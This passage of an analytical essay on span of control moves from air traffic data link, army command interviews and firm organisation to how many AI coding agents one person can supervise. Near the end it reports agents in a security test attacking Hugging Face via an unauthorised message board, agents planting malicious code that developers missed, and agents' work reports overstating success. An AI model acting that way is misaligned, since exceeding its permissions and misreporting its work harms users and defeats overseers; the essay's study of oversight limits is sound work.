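Only the fall in radio use comes from the simulations. To estimate workload, Shingledecker and colleagues relied on earlier British and French studies that attributed 35 to 50 per cent of a sector's total workload to communication. They took the lower figure and calculated that an 84 per cent fall in radio use would reduce workload by 0.84 × 0.35, or 29 per cent. They then halved that to estimate the gain in capacity, because earlier runs of a computer model of controllers' tasks had suggested that capacity rises by about half as much as workload falls. By this estimate, a sector that could take 20 aircraft (an assumed number) could take about 23.

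If airtime were the only limit, an 84 per cent cut would make room for about six times as many aircraft. The projected gain is much smaller because Shingledecker and colleagues assumed that the controller's workload is the limit. Their projection therefore cannot test that assumption. The more informative British and French figures imply that a controller who never had to communicate would still have between half and two-thirds of the work left.

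Halving the 29 per cent cut to project a 14.5 per cent gain also makes a large difference. If all of a controller's work grew in proportion to the number of aircraft, that cut would allow 41 per cent more of them. If everything except communication grew with the square of the number, as the work of checking every pair of aircraft for a possible collision might, the gain would be about 20 per cent. The projection may therefore be too low, although it also leaves out the time controllers spend on the text messages themselves, which would reduce the gain.

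Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, included that time in a separate run of the computer model. The model treats a sector as full once its tasks take up more than 70 per cent of the available time, which is about how busy the operators of simulated missiles were when they began to do markedly worse. With data link on every aircraft, the model gave a gain of 16 per cent. This is close to the other estimate but only weakly confirms it, because the halving rule came from the same model.

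Even a gain of this size could shorten delays considerably when sectors are nearly full. Eurocontrol's simulations suggested that equipping every aircraft with data link would cut the delays caused by traffic restrictions by 53 per cent.

Data link also did more than relieve the voice channel. Shingledecker and colleagues give several reasons why aircraft got better service in the simulation reported in the FAA's *User Benefits of Two-Way Data Link ATC Communications* (1995). Controllers could get onto the frequency more easily for urgent instructions. The system automated some of their communication, which gave them more time to plan, and they could hold several text exchanges at once. Their teammates could also send text messages to some aircraft while the controller spoke to others.

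Easier access to the frequency is consistent with a limit on the channel, and extra planning time is consistent with a limit on the controller's time. Help from colleagues fits neither explanation, because more people were sharing the work. Experimenters could have separated these effects by having one person do all the talking and typing, or by giving some teams a second frequency but no text.

Data link has also reduced talking in real operations, but it is still unclear whether it lets one controller handle more aircraft. Aviation Today's *Europe Moves on Datalink* (2007) reports that Eurocontrol expected 11 per cent more capacity in core European airspace once 75 per cent of en route flights had the system. Eurocontrol's earlier calculations had given the same figure for 75 per cent, so this was a projection.

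The NextGen Advisory Committee's *En Route Data Communications* (2024) reports that the American system saved almost six million minutes of communication between May 2019 and June 2024, an average of about 53 hours a day across the country. The committee's analysts estimated that flights rerouted by text flew 0.8 to 1.4 nautical miles less, which saved about ten seconds each. They did not measure how many aircraft each controller handled.

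It may also be too early to expect wider spans. Four control centres, including New York and Boston, still lacked the service in November 2024, and technical problems were holding back its use elsewhere. The air traffic evidence so far is compatible with a crowded frequency limiting the controller until other work becomes the limit. It is equally compatible with the controller's time being the only limit, because speaking on the radio occupies both the frequency and the controller.

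### What officers thought their equipment did

Some soldiers have been confident that better communication lets one commander control more subordinates. Bulen (2003), in *Maximizing Command and Control*, argued that technology would let US Army commanders control four or five units instead of the usual three, but he offered no measurements of commanders doing so. He also wrote that commanders in the Second World War routinely had up to five units, which they must have managed with much poorer communications.

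For a US Army Research Institute project, two behavioural scientists and a retired general interviewed 55 officers who had recently commanded about what made command easier or harder. The interviews took place between September 1993 and March 1994. Eleven officers described operations such as the invasion of Panama and hurricane relief, and none called the number of subordinate units a problem. The other 44 described combat missions, all but two of which were exercises.

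Of those 44 officers, 41 rated seven factors on a scale from −3 (much harder) to +3 (much easier). Ford, Mullen and Christ (1998), in *New Research on Span of Command and Control*, give these averages:

| Factor | All | Division (10 officers) | Brigade (14) | Battalion (9) | Company (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit continuity (experience of working together) | 1.88 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
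| Individual characteristics | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.13 |
| Technology | 1.27 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Organisational structure | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Task characteristics | −0.27 | 1.40 | −0.79 | −1.00 | −0.63 |
| External organisations | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.71 | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Complexity of environment | −1.68 | −0.90 | −1.79 | −2.67 | −1.38 |

Officers at every level thought technology helped, but less than having worked together before. Battalion commanders struggled most with the environment and blamed difficult terrain, poor intelligence and too little time to prepare.

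The technology rating covers both computers and communications, but the officers commented on them separately. They made 22 favourable comments and eight unfavourable ones about the Army's mobile telephone and radio systems. Division officers made seven favourable comments and no unfavourable ones. Company commanders, who depend most on radio, were the least enthusiastic, with their comments split five to four. One company commander complained of having too many radio nets. Three officers at higher levels missed being able to eavesdrop on other units, which the telephone system did not allow.

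A brigade commander said that a computer link to division gave his headquarters a lot of intelligence but no good way to pick out what mattered. The headquarters also had "tons" of data to enter and no extra people to do it. If a commander and staff are already short of time, a bigger channel can be expected to add to their work in this way.

The number of subordinates seldom bothered officers in combat units. In *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon in Training and Operational Environments* (Ford, Mullen and Christ, 1998), five brigade commanders each had six to eleven subordinate units, and only one, who had nine, said the number made command harder. Three of his nine were manoeuvre battalions, and the rest included engineers, air defence and military police. Bulen's usual span of three appears to leave out non-manoeuvre units, so the figures are not directly comparable.

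Most of the complaints about the number of subordinate units came from officers who commanded supply, maintenance and medical units. Two commanders of forward support battalions each controlled 12 units and also had to deal with units they supported but did not command. Their difficulty seems to have come more from coordination than from crowded radios. Officers in other kinds of unit also complained about coordination, especially at brigade and battalion level.

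Ratings like these can show what officers believed had helped them, but not how many more units they could have controlled, because each officer rated a single mission with the units he had. The ratings may also depend on what an officer was used to. Battalion commanders in the airborne division rated technology 2.67 on average, while those in the heavy divisions rated it 0.40. Ford and colleagues suggest that airborne officers noticed a bigger improvement because they had previously had little advanced equipment.

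Officers who rated technology highly also tended to rate their missions as more successful, with a correlation of 0.42. Good equipment may have helped them succeed, or officers may have rated everything about a successful exercise more highly. Ratings of technology and workload had a correlation of only 0.03. If communications equipment had saved commanders a lot of time, officers who found it most helpful would probably have reported less work. But none of the seven factors correlated significantly with workload, so the workload rating may have been a poor measure.

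The interviews for battalion and company commanders also put lieutenant colonels and captains together in groups of six. Ford and colleagues found these groups less productive than smaller ones, and some captains may have been reluctant to disagree with their seniors. Overall, the interviews fit a limit on time or coordination better than a channel limit, but they are weak evidence for any of the three.

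### Why cheaper questions can leave the span unchanged

Better communication may fail to widen the span of control because people respond by asking more questions. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (*Management Science*, 2014), Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this idea in manufacturing. They distinguished information technology, which helps people find answers themselves, from communication technology, which makes it easier to ask someone else.

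Their reasoning comes from a model that Luis Garicano, one of the four economists who wrote the paper, published in 2000. Workers in the model meet some problems often and others rarely. Training them to solve more kinds of problem costs money, so the firm teaches them the common ones and has them take the rest to a manager. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and passes on a share q of them, and each question takes the manager h hours. Each worker then takes up h × q of the manager's time, so

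span = 1/(h × q).

This is the formula for the commander's time budget with questions in place of reports, except that the firm can choose the number of questions by deciding how much to train its workers. It trains them until more training would cost more than it saves in managers' time.

| Change (all figures assumed) | Manager's time per question | Share of problems passed on | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
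| Starting point | 30 minutes | 20% | 10 |
| Better information, so workers solve more themselves | 30 minutes | 10% | 20 |
| Quicker communication, same training | 15 minutes | 20% | 20 |
| Quicker communication, less training | 15 minutes | 40% | 10 |
| Quicker communication, much less training | 15 minutes | 50% | 8 |

Better information should therefore give workers more autonomy and managers a wider span of control. Easier communication should reduce workers' autonomy, because they no longer need to know as much, but it could widen or narrow the span. Bloom and colleagues compare this loss of autonomy to that of ambassadors, who once decided matters of war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments, and who now mostly take instructions.

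To test these predictions, they used a 2006 telephone survey in which plant managers said how many people reported directly to them and who made various decisions. They matched the answers to records of the technology in about 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries. For information technology, they looked at software that helps production workers design and make parts (CAD/CAM), and at company-wide databases of orders, stocks and production (ERP). For communication technology, they looked at intranets, which they identified from leased lines and similar data connections between sites.

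In plants with CAD/CAM, workers had more autonomy and managers had significantly more direct subordinates. Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in plants with ERP, and less autonomy, by about the same amount, in plants with intranets. The estimated relationship between intranets and span of control was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

Bloom and colleagues calculated that making CAD/CAM software 60 per cent more common would be associated with an average span only 0.4 per cent wider. Managers with ten subordinates would each gain 0.04 of a person on average. The figure is so low partly because few plants had CAD/CAM, so most would still be without it after such an increase.

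These results count against a simple channel limit, since cheaper communication did not detectably widen the span. They are consistent with a limit on the manager's time, which eases when subordinates need to ask less. But the test of the channel was not very direct, because leased lines connect separate sites, while a plant manager and his subordinates usually work in the same building and can talk in person. An intranet may have made it easier for headquarters to reach the plant manager without changing how he communicated with his subordinates.

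The CAD/CAM result has a similar weakness. In a plant with 250 employees, the sample average, the manager's direct reports are probably supervisors, while the software mostly helps the workers below them. Firms also chose which technology to buy. A plant that makes complicated products might need both CAD/CAM and an unusual structure, although Bloom and colleagues adjusted for size, industry, country and education.

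"The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization" tests whether ERP software and intranets caused differences in plant managers' autonomy. For ERP, it uses a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier began, because nearby firms were more likely to adopt the software for reasons unrelated to how they were organised. For intranets, it uses differences in the price of leased lines between countries. Both tests supported a causal effect on autonomy. The paper has no equivalent test for CAD/CAM, so the link between CAD/CAM and wider spans is only a correlation.

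## How much AI agents report and how much of it a person can read

Supervising several AI agents at once is the best case for a reading limit, because agents write a great deal and sending it takes almost no effort. Programmers have the most experience of running several sessions (running instances of an agent) together. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who do so regularly, eight of whom usually had three sessions going. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail.

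### What an agent session sends its supervisor

A person types a request, such as to repair a failing test, and the agent then works in a loop. It calls a language model, which may write a few sentences and choose a tool, such as one that runs a command or edits a file. The agent sends the tool's result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. On average, one request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool uses.

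Along the way the supervisor receives several kinds of report:

| Kind of report | Example | If nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Running log | Commands, file contents, test results | The agent carries on |
| Question | Which of two designs to use | The agent waits |
| Permission request | Whether to run a command that deletes files | The agent waits |
| Summary | A paragraph on what the agent changed | The agent has already stopped |
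| Finished work | A set of changes to the program | The changes wait, or go in unread |

Permission requests are short, but there could be many of them. If a person had to approve every use of a tool and each approval took ten seconds (an assumed figure), the approvals for an average request to an agent would take nearly two minutes. In practice, people let agents do most things without asking. Zhu and colleagues found that nine in ten of the Codex tool calls they could time had a delay of under a quarter of a second beyond the tool's own running time, too short for a person to have approved the call. They suspect that approvals explain some of the longest delays.

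### Reports that wait without blocking each other

Unlike subordinates on a command net, who share one channel, AI agents don't have to wait their turn to report. Three agents can write to three windows at once, and each report stays there until someone opens it.

Reports still queue because a person reads one at a time. An agent that has asked a question also sits idle until the person answers, much as a drone waits for its operator, although other agents can continue. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, waiting for the person took up 92 per cent of the elapsed time. Some people had left sessions open for hours or days, but the share is still 64 per cent when each wait is capped at one hour. The agents were therefore often idle, but their supervisors were not necessarily busy reading during the waits.

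### Ten minutes' reading for each prompt

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At the average adult reading speed given earlier, 238 words a minute, that output would take about ten minutes to read. A typical session had about four user messages, so reading all its output would take about 40 minutes.

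Agents did and wrote more per prompt when the user knew the subject better, which Anthropic had a model rate from the transcript on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words, and an expert's to twelve actions and 3,200 words, which take more than 13 minutes to read. Long and colleagues quote the expert figures as if they applied to any task. Much of the difference between novices and experts comes from the work itself. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale went with 13 per cent more output, or 63 per cent more from bottom to top.

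The fan-out formula converts these figures into a span of control. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent worked for an average of 4.3 minutes on a request before handing control back. If the supervisor then needs 10.1 minutes to read what it wrote, fan-out is 4.3/10.1 + 1, or 1.4. A person who read everything could not keep even two agents busy, and if the agents worked faster, more of them would wait. By this calculation, the volume of reports limits a supervisor to fewer subordinates than any limit given by Hamilton or Graicunas.

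The result depends on what "output" includes, which Anthropic's article does not define. Zhu and colleagues count the model's reasoning, the text it shows the user, and the instructions it sends to tools. For Codex, reasoning makes up 36.8 million of 90.1 million output tokens, or 41 per cent. (A token is about three-quarters of an English word.) Nobody can read the reasoning in the logs because it is encrypted. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) notes that users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models pay for reasoning they never see.

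Many of the remaining words are commands and file edits, which a supervisor has little reason to read. Codex, for instance, often generates about 40 tokens just to wait for a command to finish or to interrupt it.

Anthropic's figure of 2,400 words probably leaves out hidden reasoning but includes the instructions to tools, judging by a rough comparison with Zhu and colleagues' totals. Those totals work out at about 4,800 output tokens, or 3,600 words, per request. Taking off 41 per cent for hidden reasoning leaves about 2,100 words, which is fairly close to Anthropic's figure. However, the two groups of users may differ, and reasoning is not recorded separately in Claude's logs.

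### How much of one agent's output a reader could follow

Long and colleagues compare the speed at which coding agents generate text, 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, with the average adult's reading speed of 5.3 tokens a second, which is 238 words a minute converted into tokens. The generation speeds come from Zhu and colleagues and are the medians for Codex and Claude while the model is generating. But an agent spends more than half of its time on a request waiting for tools to finish. Agents generated 186.9 million tokens over the 2,783 hours they spent on requests, an average of 18.7 a second.

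| Measure of the agent's speed | Tokens a second | Share a full-time reader could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, while generating | 46.8 | 11% |
| Codex, while generating | 33.9 | 16% |
| Both, including time spent on tools | 18.7 | 28% |
| Both, including time on tools but not hidden reasoning (assumed to be 41% for both) | 11.0 | 48% |

The last row is the fairest to the reader because it leaves out text that nobody can see. Someone who did nothing but read could follow about half of what one continuously working agent wrote, or 16 per cent of what three wrote. These shares are probably too high, since they treat code as ordinary prose. Long and colleagues also cite a blogger's estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person could read between 10 and 29 per cent of the code.

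A few very long requests account for much of the text, so averages make the typical request look longer than it is. In half of the requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model spent less than 29 seconds generating. At the median speeds, a model produces about 700 to 1,000 words in 29 seconds. Without hidden reasoning, that falls to 430 to 600 words, which take about two minutes to read. A supervisor could easily keep up with one agent on requests like that. But one request in a hundred kept the agent working for 44 minutes or more.

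People don't seem to read everything agents report. The median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, enough to read about 330 words if the user spent none of that time thinking or typing. Some users may have read the earlier output while the agent was still working.

One person cannot read everything that hundreds of agents write. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. If each averaged 100 words, one person would need about 490 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read them all. These were messages between agents rather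 than reports to a supervisor, so they show only how much agents can write. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the three investigators relied heavily on an AI model to go through the records, because doing so by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

### Code review at one company

The best evidence of what happens when people have to check much more work comes from code review. When programmers finish a change, they usually submit it as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

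| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that the company merged into its code | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI, and their main estimate is that AI increased output per developer by a factor of 1.46. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

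The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the share that received comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The number of commented reviews therefore rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. A fixed capacity for careful review would produce this result.

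Waits for careful review also got longer. Before the surge, one in ten of the pull requests that received comments took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests came down again, but mainly because more pull requests bypassed careful review. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging.

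Reading speed is a less likely cause. Three commented reviews a month can't use up anyone's reading time. In April 2026 the average developer's pull requests changed about 12,500 lines of code. Reading that many lines at the blogger's rate of 20 to 40 a minute would take each developer about five to ten hours a month. The rate is a rough guess, but it would have to be several times too high for reading alone to fill a working month.

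The tighter limit on reviewers was probably the effort of understanding a change well enough to criticise it, while they were also producing twice as many changes of their own. The company also chose part of the shift, because towards the end it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The AI reviewers may have already made some of the comments that people would otherwise have written. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so three commented reviews a month may have covered more code than before.

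Less human review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But programmers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so the reversal figures miss defects that nobody has found yet. A stable merge rate is also weak evidence of quality when reviewers approve so much without comment.

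### What a supervisor has to read

Supervisors may not need to read most of what agents write. The results from code review don't rule this out, and Anthropic's data support it. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Someone who leaves the choice of commands to the agent has little reason to check each one.

Agents wrote about five times as many words per prompt for experts as for novices, but experts' sessions still succeeded more often. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 28 to 33 per cent of sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent among novices. Experts may succeed partly because they know which parts of the output to read.

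A supervisor who reads less can control more agents. If the supervisor reads only 200 words after each request and takes half a minute to decide and reply (both figures are assumed), interaction time falls from 10.1 minutes to 1.3, and fan-out rises from 1.4 to 4.2. Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four sessions at once, so they had presumably stopped reading everything. One who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which suggests that replying took more time than reading logs.

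Some reports need a person's attention. Long and colleagues built a tool that alerts the supervisor when an agent asks for input, runs into an error, goes quiet for a long time or reports that it has finished. Questions and permission requests come first because the agent can't continue without an answer and some of its proposed actions may be irreversible. Errors and long silences need checking because the agent may be stuck.

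An agent's announcement that it has finished shows only that it has stopped, so the supervisor also has to see evidence that the work is right, such as the changes themselves or test results. How much to read depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Long and colleagues contrast a syntax fix with a change to a database's structure, which calls for closer attention.

The hardest case is an agent that does something nobody asked for and does not report it. The only trace may be a few lines in a long log, and the supervisor does not know which lines to look for. Exception reporting has the same weakness, but here the full record is available to anyone with time to search it.

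Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted malicious code into their programs. Ninety-four per cent failed to detect it, most often because they had barely reviewed the code. When a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. A warning takes a few seconds to read, so a lack of time to read can't explain why they ignored it.

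## Whether summaries and dashboards let one person supervise more AI agents

If people can supervise only a few AI agents because the agents write too much, condensing the reports should let one person supervise many more. By the previous section's figures, a supervisor who reads all of an agent's output can keep only one agent busy, while one who reads 200 words after each request can keep four. Developers have tried several ways to condense reports, but most also changed how the agents worked or how often they needed help.

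### Assigning agents to tickets

In late 2025, a team at OpenAI decided to have Codex, the company's coding agent, write every line of an internal tool. The team soon ran short of human attention. According to *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), most engineers could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at a time. With more, their productivity fell as they forgot which session was doing what, jumped between terminals to put agents back on course, and had to investigate long tasks that had stalled halfway.

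Kotliarskyi and colleagues blame context switching, and none of these complaints is about the length of what Codex wrote. That fits switching better than the volume of communication as an explanation of what limits span of control.

The team's remedy was Symphony, a program that assigns agents to tickets on a task board. A ticket is a written description of one piece of work, such as a bug to fix. Symphony checks the board regularly, starts an agent in a separate workspace for every open ticket, and restarts any agent that crashes or stalls. If a ticket depends on another, its agent waits until the other is finished. Engineers write the tickets and review the results, but normally leave the agents alone in between. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, the engineer who built the system describes reviewing "proof of work" packets instead of steering agents. For a new feature, a packet can include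 a video of it working in the product.

On some OpenAI teams, the number of merged pull requests rose by 500 per cent in the first three weeks. The figure comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't name the teams or give the underlying numbers, and a count of pull requests doesn't show how good the changes were or how many agents each engineer supervised. More people may also have been starting work, because a product manager and a designer could now file requests without running Codex themselves.

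Even if each engineer did supervise more agents, shorter reports were only one possible reason, because Symphony also let agents run longer without attention and kept dependent tasks from running at the same time.

In return, the engineers gave up the ability to correct an agent partway through a task, and sometimes the result missed the point entirely. When that happened, they improved the tests, documentation and instructions for next time rather than fixing the result by hand. When a vague ticket led to badly wrong work, Symphony's builder sometimes rewrote the ticket and had the agent start again. Engineers still worked directly with Codex on problems that were ambiguous or needed strong judgement, so any gain in span applies mainly to routine work.

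Symphony's builder also tried it on a small to-do list application that had not been prepared for agents. One ticket told an agent to keep filing requests for new features, which other agents then picked up. According to frantic.im, the agents constantly broke one another's work, got stuck resolving conflicting changes and struggled to get a working copy of the program. Shorter reports would not have prevented this, because the agents' work interlocked. Urwick thought a supervisor could manage only five or six people whose work interlocked.

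### An experiment with sixteen developers

Long and colleagues, of Microsoft Research and Columbia University, tested a different remedy in a controlled experiment. They first interviewed 14 developers, as described in the previous section. For 13 of them, the most agents they had ever run at once was between three and eight. The other had given small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions at once. Developers mostly started a second agent to use the time they would have spent waiting for the first.

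Some developers already condensed what they read. One found long logs overwhelming and asked agents for short summaries, and another read the agents' notes but not their code. They still lost track of their agents' tasks. One developer returned to a window and couldn't remember or find the instructions given to the agent in it.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, whose alerts the previous section described. It has three parts. A planning tool looks for tickets that would change the same file or need one another's results, and proposes which to run together. A logger records each session in full and summarizes it at two lengths. A dashboard shows the alerts and a card for each task, with one line on what the agent is doing.

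Sixteen developers from one company, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot. They worked on two small projects, a dating application and a shopping application, for up to 20 minutes each. They used ParallelPilot for one project and only GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant, for the other. Long and colleagues varied which project and which condition came first. Each project had six tickets, including two that changed the same file and two that had to be done in order.

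| Measure (averages, except the third row) | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 | Not tested |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
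| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Trust in the output (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

The peak number of agents each developer used rose by about one, or 41 per cent, and developers completed tickets 63 per cent faster. They probably also got more work done per agent, although the peak is only a rough guide to the average number they used.

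Better planning may explain much of this. Developers who felt their coordination had improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed and speed. Those who felt monitoring had improved most tended to feel more efficient. Long and colleagues call these correlations preliminary. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, particularly by asking which tasks shared files or had to come first. That habit helps even without summaries or a dashboard, and carrying it over may have made ParallelPilot's measured benefit smaller than its true benefit.

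The experiment cannot show how much people gain from reading less. Everyone who used ParallelPilot got the plan, the summaries and the alerts together, and developers without it were just as free to ignore the logs. An experimenter could measure the effect of reading less by giving everyone the same plan and alerts and varying only the length of the summaries.

The results also call for caution because Long and colleagues tested their own tool, with only 16 participants. Developers had little time in 20 minutes to forget what a session was doing, so the experiment may understate how much effort it takes to return to one after a long break. There were only six tickets, so the experiment could not measure how much more the developers who finished early might have done.

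The results suggest that dashboards do not remove a limit on how well one person can control several agents. Developers' average rating of their own ability to notice that an agent needed them rose by 2.56 points with ParallelPilot, but their rating for redirecting agents rose by only 0.19, though a small improvement could easily go undetected in a sample of 16. Nine of the 16 thought the output was equally easy to verify with or without ParallelPilot, four preferred using it for this and three preferred working without it.

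ParallelPilot also removed some effort that had been useful. Two developers said that returning to each session to work out its progress had helped them remember what it was doing. Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely, because the plan encouraged moving on to the next task.

### The work that remains after reading a summary

Long and colleagues did not require anyone to review or merge code, which let developers skip work they would normally have to do. Checking can easily outweigh the time that a summary saves. In the example from the previous section, an agent works for 4.3 minutes on each request, and the supervisor takes half a minute to decide and reply. If the supervisor also checks the result, the fan-out formula gives these numbers of agents:

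| Time to check each result (assumed) | With a 200-word summary | With nothing to read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| 2 minutes | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 minutes | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Removing the summary would more than double the number of agents one person could supervise if they did no checking, but it would make almost no difference with five minutes of checking. Condensing reports therefore helps most where a supervisor can accept results without much inspection.

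Programmers who use several agents often say that review limits how many they can run. In *New trend*, Gergely quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who at first saw little point in running several agents because one already produced code faster than he could review it. Willison later found that he could run research, maintenance and closely directed tasks alongside his main work, but he could still review and land only one significant change at a time. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely that he had cut back on parallel agents because his mind could review only so much.

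In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) advises developers to run only as many agents as they can review properly, which he puts in the low single digits for most people. He bases this on Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that cannot be divided among processors limits how much extra processors can speed it up. He argues that when a developer runs several agents, the part that cannot be divided is the developer's own judgement.

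The fan-out formula gives the same kind of limit. If, for example, an agent takes 15 minutes on a task and the developer takes five minutes to check it, four agents keep the developer checking all the time, and a fifth only adds to the unchecked work.

Osmani suggests reviewing several agents' work in one sitting, so the developer switches less often, and having agents demonstrate routine points with tests or screenshots. He also keeps difficult design decisions and strange bugs out of the parallel work, because those tasks depend mostly on judgement.

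Judging agents' work for hours is tiring as well as slow. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) recalls Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel can leave a person worn out for the day by 11 in the morning. The fan-out formula assumes that checking goes as quickly in the fourth hour as in the first, so it may overestimate how many agents someone can supervise for a whole day. But this evidence comes from the recollections of people who write about their work, and nobody timed that work.

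### From two agents to a dozen

In March 2026, the developer Rémy Duthu limited himself to two AI agents because a third overwhelmed him. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, published eleven weeks later on 8 June, Duthu (2026) says that he now runs as many as a dozen and feels less frazzled than he did with two.

Duthu gives two reasons. Agents had become able to complete a whole task without help, and a new screen in Claude Code showed him which session was waiting for him. The screen also made it easier to find old sessions. Before, when a reviewer asked about a change days later, he had lost hours trying to find the agent that wrote it. This kind of time lost to switching between agents does not appear in experiments that last 20 minutes.

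Duthu says he is now limited by how many sessions need him in the same five minutes, rather than by the total, and that more than two almost never do. Suppose ten sessions each need him once an hour at random times. More than two would then need him within the same five minutes about 5 per cent of the time. If each needed him four times an hour, the figure would be about 65 per cent. On these figures, the agents' greater independence accounts for most of the change, since a better screen helps him find the waiting session but does not reduce how many are waiting. He adds that two interruptions at once disrupt him as much as they ever did.

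Duthu's dozen sessions also include some idle ones. He keeps a session available until its code is approved, merged and in use, in case someone asks for a change. The number of open sessions therefore overstates how many agents he is supervising at any moment.

More of the work also fell on his colleagues, who had more to review, and this is partly why his own output took him less effort. In three weeks he used agents to close about 30 small issues, and he admits that code review got worse. He thinks the team is faster overall, but he isn't sure that all 30 issues deserved a reviewer's time. For simple changes, his team is moving towards having the reviewer read the issue and the test, check that the change does what the issue asked, and trust the rest. He did not yet know whether this would work. His employer, Mergify, sells tools for merging code, so it has an interest in people producing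 more code.

Duthu and Osmani give different numbers partly because they are counting different things. Osmani's low single digit is the number of agents whose work one person can review properly, while Duthu's dozen is the number of sessions one person can keep open when colleagues share the reviewing. Both found that review became the bottleneck as agents got faster.

### How far to trust agents' own reports

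Supervisors could check less if agents' reports were reliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions, comparing each claim with the agent's own record of what it had done. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not support it. Of the reports, 162, or 37 per cent, contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the share of reports with a false claim is probably lower.

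Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69 per cent overstated how far the agent had succeeded. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

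A dashboard would probably have marked that task as complete, and passing tests might have reassured the supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests and that an agent would do what its plan said. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Shorter approval messages would not necessarily help them.

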